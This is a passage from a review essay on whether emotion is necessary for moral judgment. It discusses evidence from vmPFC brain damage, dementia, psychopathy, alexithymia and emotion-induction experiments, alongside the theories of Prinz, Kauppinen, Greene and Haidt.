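Every participant read 50 short scenarios. Eighteen raised no moral question, 11 were "impersonal" moral scenarios such as the switch case, and 21 were "personal" ones such as the footbridge case. Ten other healthy people had rated how emotionally charged the proposed actions were on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.9 for the personal scenarios and 3.0 for the impersonal ones.

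The patients answered much like everyone else on the non-moral and impersonal scenarios. Their answers differed on 13 personal scenarios that the researchers called "high-conflict", because healthy people disagreed about them and took longer to answer. Most of the 13 were sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In one, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of villagers unless a parent smothers a crying baby. Researchers call endorsing the harm the "utilitarian response", although someone can give it without being a utilitarian.

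The odds that a patient endorsed the harm in these scenarios were 4.70 times the odds for a healthy person and 5.38 times the odds for a person with other brain damage. If healthy people endorsed a particular harm half the time, an odds ratio of 4.70 would mean that patients endorsed it about 82% of the time. These estimates are rough because there were only six patients, and the difference from healthy people barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. But in all 13 scenarios, a larger share of patients than of either comparison group endorsed the harm.

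The other eight personal scenarios, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, were "low-conflict". All six patients rejected the harm in all eight, even though healthy people had rated these actions as no less emotionally charged than those in the high-conflict scenarios. If the patients felt little horror at smothering a baby, they presumably felt little at abandoning one, yet they still rejected it.

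Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules, including one against harming people and one in favour of saving as many as possible. Abandoning a baby for convenience breaks the first rule and saves nobody, so the patients reject it like everybody else. When the two rules conflict, healthy people's horror often leads them to reject the harm, while the patients are more likely to accept it to save more people.

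If this is right, someone can reach a moral verdict by applying a rule while feeling very little. Kauppinen can accept this because he thinks verdicts are beliefs. Prinz could say that the patients were only repeating memorized sentences, or that they still felt enough to judge. The second reply has some support, because people with vmPFC damage can still get angry, sometimes more easily than before.

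Another problem is that Koenigs and colleagues asked the patients "Would you … in order to …?" and not "Is it wrong?" A person may think an act wrong and admit that she would do it, or think it right and know that she couldn't bring herself to do it. Koenigs and colleagues argued that if emotion merely followed moral judgment, as Hauser and Mikhail had proposed, patients with reduced emotion should answer normally. But even on that view, horror might stop people from pushing. Patients without it would then say they would push, even if pushing seemed as wrong to them as to anyone else.

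### Verdicts on other people's acts

Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, avoided this problem by asking participants to judge the morality of other people's actions. Nine patients with vmPFC damage, seven people with other brain damage and eight healthy people rated actions in short stories from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally permissible). The stories varied in whether the agent expected to cause harm and whether anyone was harmed. For example, a woman might put sugar in her friend's coffee believing it is poison, or poison believing it is sugar.

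The patients gave normal ratings to harmless acts, accidental harms and successful attempts to harm. But they rated failed attempts as much more permissible than either comparison group did. All nine patients rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidental harms.

Young and colleagues explain this with earlier evidence that such patients respond fairly normally to actual outcomes, such as losing money, but not to events they have to infer or imagine. When the friend drinks harmless coffee, the only bad thing is the woman's intention, and that may not upset the patients as it upsets others. The patients did notice the intention, since they still rated failed attempts as less permissible than innocent acts. The patients in *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering* (2018) also did about as well as comparison groups at detecting other people's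 intentions, though results on this question are mixed.

This is better evidence that emotion influences judgments about wrongness than the 2007 study provides, because participants here made such judgments. But the emotional explanation is still an inference, since Young and colleagues did not measure what participants felt during the task.

Ratings like these allow time to think, so they may not reflect a person's first reaction to an act. *Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is associated with impairments* (2018) comes closer to measuring that reaction. People judged target actions while distracting actions, some of them moral transgressions, also influenced their answers. A statistical model separated their unintended reactions to the distractions from their deliberate judgments of the targets. Patients with vmPFC damage had weaker unintended reactions to the moral transgressions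 than others did, but not to unpleasant distractions unrelated to morality. This result favors sentimentalism, because an unintended reaction is more like an intuition than a considered rating is. But the patients' deliberate judgments were also less accurate, so the damage does not seem to affect only intuitions.

### Arousal, dementia and the hippocampus

If reduced emotion explains these verdicts, measures of emotion should vary with them. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (2012) describes a study by Moretto and colleagues that recorded skin conductance, which rises with sweating, during moral dilemmas. Healthy people with stronger responses were less inclined to endorse harm for the greater good, and patients with vmPFC damage showed no such response before endorsing it. This links arousal to the answers more directly than tests with unpleasant pictures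 do. However, sweating doesn't show which emotion someone feels, and a healthy person might sweat because she finds the decision difficult.

The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, a disease in which parts of the frontal and temporal lobes waste away, provides similar evidence. People with this disease lose normal emotional reactions early, and may be unconcerned about losing a job. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014) reports that Mendez and colleagues and several later teams found these patients more likely than others to endorse harm in high-conflict personal dilemmas.

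Van den Stock, Stam and colleagues (2017), in *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, gave a Dutch translation of the 50 scenarios to 13 patients with this dementia and 19 healthy people. The patients endorsed more of the harms in the low-conflict scenarios than the healthy people did, whereas Koenigs's patients had rejected all of these harms. One of these scenarios asks whether you would leave a bleeding man by the roadside to protect your car's leather seats. It is odd to call a "yes" "utilitarian", since the man will probably lose his leg.

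Patients' frequent endorsement of these harms could reflect reduced emotion, but dementia also affects other abilities. The 13 patients did worse than the healthy group on tests of memory, reasoning and language. Van den Stock and colleagues still found that answers to low-conflict dilemmas were related to how well patients processed emotional faces, even after adjusting for general mental ability and grammar. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* (2025) found that dementia patients with a thinner cortex in and around the right vmPFC were less averse to harming others. Cortical thickness in this region did not predict how averse they were to harming themselves, so the damage had not simply made them indifferent to harm in general.

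Damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and closely connected to the vmPFC, has the opposite effect on moral answers. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave the same scenarios, with British details, to five men with damage to both hippocampi and 11 healthy men. The patients endorsed sacrificing one person to save others less often than the healthy men did. They also showed stronger skin-conductance responses and said they had decided by emotional instinct.

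So brain damage in general does not make people more willing to sacrifice others. In these small studies, accepting the sacrifice was associated with weaker arousal than rejecting it, as we would expect if emotion influences the answers. But McCormick and colleagues attribute their result partly to imagination. The healthy men said they had pictured what would follow from each choice and weighed the future benefits against their aversion to causing harm. The patients had trouble picturing scenes, so they may have relied almost entirely on the aversion.

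*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a later review by McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), reports that vmPFC damage can also make it harder to imagine scenes. Patients who don't vividly picture the heavy man falling have less to be horrified by, so their answers might differ because of what they imagine, and not only because they have lost the capacity for horror.

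### Greene's dual-process account

The best-known explanation of these findings is the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process account. On this account, the footbridge case sets off a fast emotional process that makes people averse to shoving a man to his death, and a slower, more effortful process that compares one death with five. To approve of pushing, a person usually has to overcome the aversion. The switch case arouses much less aversion, so most people judge it by the number of lives saved. Damage to the vmPFC weakens the aversion to pushing, so patients tend to judge the footbridge case as most people judge the switch case.

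Greene and his colleagues based the account on brain scans and response times. In 2001 they reported more activity in areas then associated with emotion when people considered personal dilemmas, and slower answers when people approved of the harm. But Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that the scans differed between kinds of scenario, not between people who approved and people who refused. When the team compared those two answers in 2004, activity in some areas associated with emotion predicted utilitarian answers. Greene and his colleagues argued that this did not necessarily undermine their account, though it did count against treating utilitarian answers as wholly unemotional.

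Quinlan and Cohen's main complaint is that researchers infer how someone reasoned from the answer she gave. They argue that this inference relies on three untested assumptions:

- People use only two kinds of reasoning in these cases, one about consequences and one about forbidden acts.
- Each kind always leads to the same answer, so reasoning about consequences always favours saving more people.
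- People carry out both kinds of reasoning without error.

If any of these assumptions is false, a "yes" to pushing does not show that the person weighed the lives. She might have answered at random, or thought about what a brave person would do. Quinlan and Cohen conclude that an experiment that relies on these assumptions cannot test the account.

This is a good objection to inferring utilitarian reasoning from a single answer. It is a weaker objection to the conclusion that Koenigs's patients lacked something that makes other people refuse. If the patients had answered at random, or had been indifferent to other people, they would have endorsed more harms in the difficult cases, but they would also have endorsed some of the low-conflict harms, and they endorsed none. Their answers still don't show that they did any special utilitarian reasoning. *Cold or calculating?* (2013) links utilitarian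 judgments in healthy people to a reduced aversion to harming others, which suggests that people may give these answers because they feel less, without reasoning more.

Other critics think the patients count against Greene's account. Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza pointed out that the patients' damage extended into a frontal area that Greene had linked to utilitarian judgment. If that area produces utilitarian judgments, patients with damage to it should make fewer of them. Greene replied that the important damage was in the middle of the prefrontal cortex and had removed the aversion, leaving the other area nothing to overcome. The critics were not persuaded, and *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* (Hu and Jiang, 2014) describes the region's exact function as still unclear.

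Later work has complicated the account further. Shenhav and Greene proposed that the vmPFC combines emotional responses with other considerations to produce an overall judgment. If so, damage might leave the aversion intact but stop it from influencing the judgment. Messimeris and colleagues also report a later finding that patients endorsed sacrificing one person more often than healthy people did in both personal and impersonal dilemmas, contrary to the finding of Koenigs and colleagues.

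The ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses, creates a different difficulty. In an early study, patients with vmPFC damage turned down unfair offers more often than healthy people, which looks like too much emotion rather than too little. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (2008) concluded that altered emotional responsiveness alone could not explain both results. In their 2007 paper, Koenigs and colleagues had already suggested a way to reconcile them: the damage weakens sympathy and guilt but also makes it harder for patients to control anger at direct provocation. That is plausible, but the evidence from the game is no longer so clear. According to Messimeris and colleagues, one later study found normal refusal rates when the money was available in cash, and another found that patients accepted unfair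 offers more readily than healthy people did.

### Do the patients judge without being moved?

The philosopher Adina Roskies used patients with this kind of damage to argue against motive internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. Her argument, from 2003, goes roughly like this:

1. People who suffer vmPFC damage as adults can make sincere moral judgments.
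2. They are sometimes not moved at all by those judgments.
3. So moral judgments do not necessarily motivate.

Roskies supported the first premise by pointing out that these patients learned moral language before their injuries and still reason competently about moral questions. She supported the second by citing their troubled conduct and their weak skin responses to upsetting pictures. If she is right, the patients are a problem for Prinz's account, because a judgment that consisted of anger or guilt would motivate. Kauppinen could reply that the patients have lost many of their intuitions but kept their moral beliefs, which need not motivate.

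Some internalists deny the first premise and say that the patients use "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong. Roskies found it hard to believe that the injury had changed what the patients meant by the word. The study by Young and colleagues supports her, because patients who were only reporting conventional opinion would have condemned a failed poisoning as strongly as everyone else.

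The second premise is more doubtful. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that internalism concerns a person's judgment about what she herself ought to do in her present situation, while the evidence that patients judge normally comes mostly from hypothetical cases. EVR might have been able to explain why people shouldn't risk their families' savings without ever concluding that he must not risk his own. And a weak skin response to a picture does not show that someone lacks the motivation to act on a moral judgment, since a person can be motivated while calm.

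In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) let people choose, before each of 40 pictures of child refugees, whether to focus on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The 13 patients with vmPFC damage chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for people with other brain damage and 37% for healthy people. The researchers had expected the patients with vmPFC damage to avoid empathy, but these patients did not. The experiment did not test moral judgment, and choosing to think about a refugee's feelings is much easier than helping her. But the result is evidence against the idea that these patients have no interest in how other people feel.

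Internalists can also weaken their thesis. Michael Smith holds that a moral judgment motivates a person unless she is practically irrational. EVR could think about restaurants for hours without choosing where to eat, and he seems to have had general difficulty acting on his judgments. If so, he is not a counterexample to Smith's view. Roskies objected that such qualifications leave internalism with little content specific to moral judgment. Even so, the patients are a bigger problem for Prinz than for Smith, because Prinz holds that the emotion is part of the judgment and cannot explain its absence simply by appealing to irrationality.

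### Damage in early childhood

The adults in these studies had lived with normal emotions for decades before their injuries. When one refuses to abandon a baby, he may be applying a rule he learned as a child because breaking it made him feel guilty. He may also remember how such acts used to seem to him. People whose vmPFC was damaged in infancy have much less of this emotional history to rely on, so they provide a better test of whether people can learn to make moral judgments without the usual emotions.

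*Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. They had normal basic mental abilities but behaved very badly towards others, as people injured in adulthood do, and their moral reasoning was also defective, which is not the case in people injured later. The researchers compared their condition to psychopathy. *The Comportmental Learning Disabilities of Early Frontal Lobe Damage* (Price, Daffner and colleagues, 1990) had reported two similar adults whose moral development had stopped at an immature stage.

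Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, studied patients who had suffered vmPFC damage as children or adolescents. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014), these patients were more likely than any other group to endorse breaking a moral rule for their own benefit. One said it would be fine to lie on a CV or to harm an annoying boss. Patients injured before age five endorsed such acts most often, followed by those injured at school age. People injured as adults, like healthy people, rarely endorsed them.

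We would expect this if children need emotions such as guilt to learn that selfish acts are wrong, and if adults can keep the lesson after losing much of the emotion. Nichols could accept this explanation without making emotion part of the judgment. The results also don't show that the early-injured patients cannot make moral judgments. They answered normally when a minor wrong would help other people, as when a lie would protect someone from injury, which suggests they recognise other people's welfare as a reason. The question was again "Would you …?", so a patient who said he would lie on his CV may still have thought it wrong.

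Early damage also affects more than emotion. Anderson's two patients paid little attention to the future consequences of their choices, and attempts to correct their behaviour failed. A rationalist could argue that children with such damage would have trouble learning any complicated set of rules, whether or not moral judgments involve emotion.

More cases would help to separate these explanations, but they are rare. Anderson and Tranel (2009) quote an early warning by Ackerly and Benton that doctors needed to study more people with damage from birth or early childhood before they could classify the condition. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a 14-year-old boy born with a malformed left vmPFC. The researchers knew of no earlier detailed account of how such a malformation affects behaviour.

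## Moral judgment in psychopathy and alexithymia

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes shallow emotions, little empathy or guilt, dishonesty and poor impulse control. Signs of it often appear in childhood, so most people with psychopathy, unlike adults with vmPFC damage, have not had decades of normal emotions to learn from. If children need guilt to learn that stealing is wrong, someone who has hardly ever felt guilty should have trouble learning it.

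A person might need emotion to acquire the concept of wrongness, or later to apply it to a new case or to care about the answer. Similarly, a man who goes blind at forty still has the concept of red, which he acquired through sight, but he can't apply it to an apple by looking, and he may or may not care what colour the apple is.

According to Prinz's theory, people need emotion to apply the concept of wrongness. A psychopath who gets angry when someone robs him but feels no guilt when he robs others has only half of the disposition that Prinz requires for a moral sentiment, so he should not be able to judge that stealing is wrong. Kauppinen's theory implies only that he would lack the intuition that stealing is wrong.

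### Would it still be wrong if the teacher allowed it?

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues studied whether children distinguish moral rules from conventions. In their moral/conventional task, an experimenter describes a child who talks in class and another who hits a classmate, then asks whether each act was all right, how bad it was, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. As Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), even three-year-olds reliably say that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is not. Children also tend to think that hitting is worse and that conventions, unlike the rule against hitting, may differ from place to place.

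In 1995 James Blair gave the moral/conventional task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. They judged whether each act was permissible, how serious it was, and whether an authority could make it acceptable. The other offenders distinguished moral from conventional offences on all three measures, but the psychopathic offenders did not distinguish them significantly on any. The psychopathic offenders tended to say that conventional offences, too, would be wrong even if an authority allowed them. Blair had expected them to treat hitting like talking in class, as something a teacher could permit. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining their answers.

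Blair attributed this result to psychopaths' lack of empathy. Most people are distressed by a victim's pain and come to see it as a reason not to hit, even if a teacher allows hitting. Someone who feels no such distress knows only that hitting and talking are both against the rules, and may see no important difference between them. A lack of empathy does not explain why the psychopathic offenders gave the stricter answer to both. Blair suggested that they wanted to show they had learned the rules, which is plausible for men who hoped to be released.

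A second study by Blair and his colleagues in the same year only partly confirmed the result. According to Eggers, the psychopathic offenders again failed to distinguish moral from conventional offences when judging whether the acts were permissible and whether that depended on authority, but this time they judged the moral offences significantly more serious.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, asked 109 prisoners to pick out the acts on a list that people regard as wrong even where no rule forbids them. They told the prisoners that half of the acts fit this description, to discourage them from trying to make a good impression by calling every act wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

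This study is the best evidence that psychopaths can tell the two kinds of act apart, since its sample was much larger than Blair's and the prisoners could not condemn everything. However, a prisoner could do well by knowing how other people classify the acts, even if he did not think hitting was especially wrong. So the result is stronger evidence about psychopaths' knowledge of morality than about how acts seem to them.

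Nichols found that emotion can affect answers to the task in ordinary people. Participants in his study said it would be wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his own water before drinking it, even if the host had said it was all right. Participants who were less easily disgusted were more willing to let the host decide. This supports Nichols's view that emotion makes some rules seem independent of authority. But spitting in one's own glass is bad manners and hardly a moral offence, so thinking that a rule is moral must involve more than thinking that it is independent of authority.

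### Eggers's charge of circularity

Many philosophers and psychologists have concluded from Blair's results that psychopaths do not make genuine moral judgments. On this view, a psychopath who says that hitting is wrong is only repeating what other people say. Eggers objects that the offenders made the wrong kind of error to support this conclusion. They gave rules about manners the authority that most people reserve for morality. The conclusion would fit better if they had treated hitting as a mere convention, and so denied that the rule against it had any special authority.

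His main objection concerns the questions themselves, and goes roughly as follows:

1. When most people say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, they are making a moral judgment.
2. Psychopaths answer the same question, often in the same words.
3. So, without a reason to interpret their answers differently, we should take them to be making moral judgments too.
4. If we do, we can't use these answers as evidence that psychopaths make no moral judgments.
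5. If we refuse to because psychopaths make no moral judgments, we assume what we set out to prove.

A sentimentalist might deny the first premise and say that the question is about what kind of rule forbids hitting, not about what is wrong. Eggers replies that anyone who answers it is specifying when hitting would be wrong, which is itself a moral matter. He notes that the sentimentalists Simon Blackburn and Gibbard agree. The question about seriousness is an even clearer case, since someone who says that hitting is worse than interrupting seems to be comparing the two morally.

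A better reply is to leave open what the offenders mean by "wrong". Suppose a man learning English calls every fruit in the market "ripe", including the hard green bananas. We can conclude from this pattern that he doesn't know what "ripe" means, without first deciding whether any one of his remarks was a judgment about ripeness. A sentimentalist can likewise use the overall pattern of a psychopath's answers to argue, without incoherence or circularity, that he does not mean what others mean by "wrong".

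But the pattern Blair found is not strange enough to support that conclusion. Some religious people think certain rules about dress bind everyone, whatever a teacher or restaurant manager says. Others may find this excessive, but they don't conclude that these people lack moral concepts. The sentimentalist could add that psychopaths rarely mention victims and don't seem to care about them. That is some further evidence, but a rationalist can reply that psychopaths know hitting is wrong but are poor at saying why, or don't care that it is.

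### How psychopathic offenders answer sacrificial dilemmas

Sacrificial dilemmas test whether psychopaths apply moral concepts to unfamiliar cases in the usual way. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave seven impersonal and 14 personal dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. During a stressful task, the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic offenders. Yet all three groups endorsed more harm in the impersonal dilemmas than in the personal ones, and their answers did not differ significantly on either type.

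Cima and colleagues concluded that people don't need normal social emotions to judge such cases. But the study had only 14 psychopathic offenders, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The psychopathic offenders endorsed the harm more often than the comparison groups in eight of the eleven personal dilemmas that involved harming someone to benefit others. In four of those eight, the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points.

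The title's claim that psychopaths "don't care" also goes beyond the dilemma results. Participants were again asked "Would you X?", and someone who knew that pushing was wrong but didn't care would presumably be more willing than other people to say yes. The psychopathic offenders were not significantly more willing, though they may have given the answers they thought would make them look good. The evidence that they care less comes mainly from their crimes and clinical interviews, but the other offenders had also committed serious crimes.

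Tassy and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students whether the harmful act in each of ten dilemmas was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with stronger psychopathic traits gave more utilitarian answers about what they would do, but not about what was acceptable. The traits that reflect reduced emotion mattered most. We would expect this if those traits affect how much people care about a moral verdict but not the verdict itself. The result fits Kauppinen's view that moral beliefs need not motivate. But students who score fairly high on a questionnaire are very different from clinically diagnosed offenders, and presumably feel a good deal of guilt.

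*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The studies used sacrificial dilemmas and tests of moral reasoning, which ask people to rank reasons for and against an act such as stealing a drug to save one's wife. The analysis did not include the moral/conventional task. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.14, which means that differences in psychopathy account for about 2% of the variation in answers. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas alone and 0.10 for moral reasoning, though the result for moral reasoning could be due to chance.

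Even these figures may be too high, since the average correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The results also fit Greene's account poorly. If a lack of horror makes psychopaths more willing to sacrifice people, the effect should be largest in personal dilemmas such as the footbridge case. Among studies that reported the two types separately, the correlation was 0.06 for personal dilemmas and 0.09 for impersonal ones.

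This is good evidence that psychopathic traits make little difference to the answers people give, but less informative about severe psychopathy. Most of the studies used questionnaires with students or members of the public. Only two of the samples that answered sacrificial dilemmas were made up of offenders. The correlation for those two was 0.19, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Averaging may also hide effects that cancel out. In *Rational, emotional, or both*, a study of criminal offenders, total psychopathy scores were unrelated to moral decisions, but separate components were related to them in different ways. If a lack of empathy makes someone more willing to push the man and another trait makes him less willing, his total score will predict very little.

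Dilemmas may also not be the best test of moral judgment in psychopathy. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, and so may miss whether someone regards another person's distress as a reason. The study separated judgments about causing fear from judgments about causing physical harm, and found an effect of psychopathy in members of the public. In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) asked 222 male offenders how much they supported five kinds of moral concern. Those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness. Marshall and colleagues combined several studies of this kind and found a similar pattern. The correlation between psychopathy and concern about harm was −0.26, which was stronger than the correlation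 for dilemmas.

Psychopathy seems to affect how much weight people say they give to suffering more than it affects their verdicts in particular cases. It is hard to say whether this is a difference in caring or in moral belief, because someone who gives suffering little weight might also believe that it matters little. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some Americans whether they personally found an act acceptable and asked others whether society would. The results suggested that people with stronger psychopathic traits differ from others both in their personal standards and in their understanding of society's standards.

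### Maibom on psychopaths as bad reasoners

Heidi Maibom argued in 2005 that psychopaths' moral problems come from faulty reasoning about what to do. Psychopaths often abandon their own plans or fail to take obvious steps towards their goals, which suggests that the problem extends beyond morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, May follows Maibom in holding that rational deficits explain psychopaths' moral judgments better than emotional deficits do.

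A 1987 experiment by Joseph Newman and his colleagues illustrates the kind of deficit that supports this view. Prisoners played a card game in which the chance of winning fell steadily, and they could stop whenever they liked. Psychopathic prisoners played longer than the others and lost more money. The difference disappeared when the experimenters showed players their recent results and made them wait five seconds before the next card. The psychopathic prisoners could evidently use the information when they had to stop and consider it.

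If psychopaths have trouble attending to their own losses while they pursue a prize, they may also have trouble attending to a victim. A rationalist can then accept that psychopaths' moral judgments are unusual but deny that missing emotion is the cause. The link between IQ and performance in the forced-choice study also partly fits Maibom's view. A sentimentalist can reply that most people stop playing the card game because losing money worries them, so the prisoners' bad reasoning may itself come from weak emotion. The game does not show whether the bad reasoning or the weak emotion comes first.

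The dispute matters most for how people acquire moral concepts. Researchers writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology report that juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits showed a wider range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults with such traits. They suggest that moral reasoning may improve with age, or that adults may just be better at giving acceptable answers. If it does improve, psychopaths may learn slowly, and without much guilt, what other people learn as children. This would count against the claim that people need normal guilt to acquire moral concepts. But psychopaths can still get angry, and most have probably felt some sympathy or shame, so studying them cannot show whether a person with no emotions could learn that anything is wrong.

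### Emotions that people cannot identify

People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their own emotions. A woman with alexithymia might notice her pounding heart and tight stomach after a quarrel and wonder if she is ill, when in fact she is angry. Researchers usually measure the trait with the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, a questionnaire on which people report whether they are often confused about what they feel.

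People with alexithymia have emotions but lack easy access to them, so alexithymia tests a different claim from psychopathy. Suppose a woman with alexithymia imagines pushing a man off a footbridge and is horrified, but can't tell what she is feeling. If her impression that the push is wrong consists of horror, she could still have that impression, since she doesn't need to classify the horror to feel it. But if people reach moral verdicts by noticing their emotions and treating them as evidence, she should have more trouble than others. Eggers quotes Prinz as writing that when people make a moral evaluation, they "introspect and report the intensity of their feelings". That description fits Eggers's theory, that moral judgments are beliefs about emotions, better than it fits Prinz's own.

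In 2011, Nancy Koven tested whether people's access to their own emotions affects their moral judgments. She gave 86 people three questionnaires about how they deal with their emotions, including the Toronto scale, and a set of difficult personal dilemmas. A statistical analysis of the questionnaires found two underlying traits, how clearly people understood their emotions and how much attention they paid to them. People with less clarity gave more utilitarian responses to the dilemmas, even after Koven controlled for verbal and abstract reasoning. This supports the idea that people consult their feelings when they answer.

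Patil and Silani (2014), in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, also found that people with more alexithymia were more willing to endorse harm in personal dilemmas, but their analysis traced this to lower empathic concern, or sympathy for people in trouble. In another study that year, they found that people with more alexithymia judged accidental harms more acceptable, and lower empathic concern again appeared to explain the result. If so, alexithymia may change verdicts because people feel less for the victim rather than because they can't identify what they feel. Questionnaires completed at the same time can't establish which trait causes which, but the results make alexithymia a less clean test of the role of access to one's own feelings than it first appears.

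Cecchetto and colleagues (2018) recorded skin conductance and heart rate while people decided what to do in moral dilemmas, and asked how unpleasant and arousing the decisions were. People with more alexithymia had weaker bodily responses but rated the decisions as about equally unpleasant and arousing. The definition of alexithymia would suggest nearly the opposite, a difference in what people report rather than in their bodily responses. Their choices also did not differ from those of other participants. These results are a difficulty for Prinz, who takes emotions to be perceptions of bodily changes, though an overall measure of arousal could miss changes that matter to a particular emotion. The lack of a difference in choices also means that the earlier link between alexithymia and utilitarian responses is not entirely reliable.

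### Separating alexithymia from autism

Alexithymia is much more common in autistic people than in others. A 2019 meta-analysis by Kinnaird and colleagues found it in about half of autistic participants and about one in twenty people in the comparison groups. Researchers who compare autistic people with others may therefore mistake effects of alexithymia for effects of autism.

Brewer and colleagues (2015) compared autistic and non-autistic people with similar levels of alexithymia. Participants read statements that would arouse an emotion in a listener, and said which emotion each would arouse and how morally acceptable it would be to say it. Being autistic did not by itself predict how acceptable people found the statements. Alexithymia predicted these judgments only among non-autistic participants. Autistic participants did not seem to base their judgments on the emotions the statements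 would arouse.

This suggests that two people can apply a moral concept in much the same way while only one of them relies on emotional information. That is a problem for any theory on which everyone judges by consulting feelings, but less so for Kauppinen, who can say that the autistic participants had moral beliefs about the statements that did not come from intuitions. The study also could not rule out that they felt something about the statements without relying on that feeling to judge them.

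Patil and colleagues (2016) gave emotionally charged sacrificial dilemmas to autistic adults with normal intelligence and to a comparison group. The two groups endorsed the harm about as often, but this similarity hid opposite tendencies linked to alexithymic and autistic traits. People with more alexithymic traits gave more utilitarian responses, apparently because they felt less concern for the victim, while people with more autistic traits gave fewer, apparently because distressing social situations upset them more. The autistic participants also seemed to use their non-verbal reasoning ability to strictly follow rules against harm.

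A researcher who looked only at the overall averages might have concluded that emotion made no difference to the autistic adults' answers. Averages could also hide an effect of emotion in some studies of psychopathy that found no difference between groups. But Patil and colleagues do not show that anyone needs emotion to apply moral concepts, because a person who endorses the push has applied them too. People with alexithymia usually have emotions from childhood, whether or not they can name them, so studying them tells us little about whether anyone could acquire moral concepts without emotion. For example, a child who can't say that she feels guilty may still stop hitting her brother because of how she feels afterwards.

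## Whether changing people's emotions changes their moral verdicts

People with brain damage, psychopathy or alexithymia differ from others in more than their emotions, so it is often unclear whether emotion explains their unusual verdicts. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing the emotions of ordinary people and asking them to judge the same acts. Many of these experiments grew out of Haidt's theory of moral judgment.

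Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, called this theory the social intuitionist model. On this model, a woman who hears about a case of incest feels a flash of revulsion and immediately judges it wrong. She looks for reasons only afterwards, usually because somebody has asked for them. Haidt calls the model social because he thinks people change each other's minds more often than their own. The woman's reasons may set off a new gut reaction in a friend, and her friends' verdicts can sway her even if they give no reasons. Haidt thinks people can reason their way to a different verdict by themselves, but rarely do.

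The experiments bear on whether emotion can alter a moral verdict in combination with other causes, and on whether an emotion can produce a verdict by itself, even about an act the person would otherwise find innocent. Eggers points out that Sauer treats these two claims as interchangeable. But emotion might alter verdicts without being able to produce any by itself.

### Hypnosis, bad smells and noises

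Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, told people under hypnosis that they would feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read a certain word, and that they would forget the instruction. The word was "take" for half of the groups and "often" for the rest. Participants then read six stories about wrongdoing, three with their word and three without it. In one story, a congressman either "will take bribes" from the tobacco lobby or "is often bribed" by it, depending on the version. Participants rated how wrong each act was by marking a line, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

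Of the 64 participants, the researchers analysed only the 45 who had forgotten the instruction. These people gave an average rating of 73.9 when their word appeared and 64.7 when it did not. The effect varied a lot between stories. The word raised the rating for a sexual relationship between second cousins from 43 to 68, but it made no difference to the rating for a man who ate his dead dog. (Participants found the dog story very disgusting even without the word, so there was little room for more disgust.)

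A second experiment, which analysed 63 of 94 participants, found a smaller difference (73.4 against 69.6) that was statistically significant on one test but not on another. The word did not significantly change how people rated related matters such as indoor shopping malls, which is some evidence that the disgust had not just made them negative about everything.

*Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, 2008) reports four experiments that aroused disgust without hypnosis. People judged various acts while smelling a foul spray, while sitting in a filthy work area, after recalling a disgusting experience, or after watching a disgusting film clip. Disgusted participants judged more harshly than others, but in the last three experiments this was true only of people who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations. Sadness did not have the same effect.

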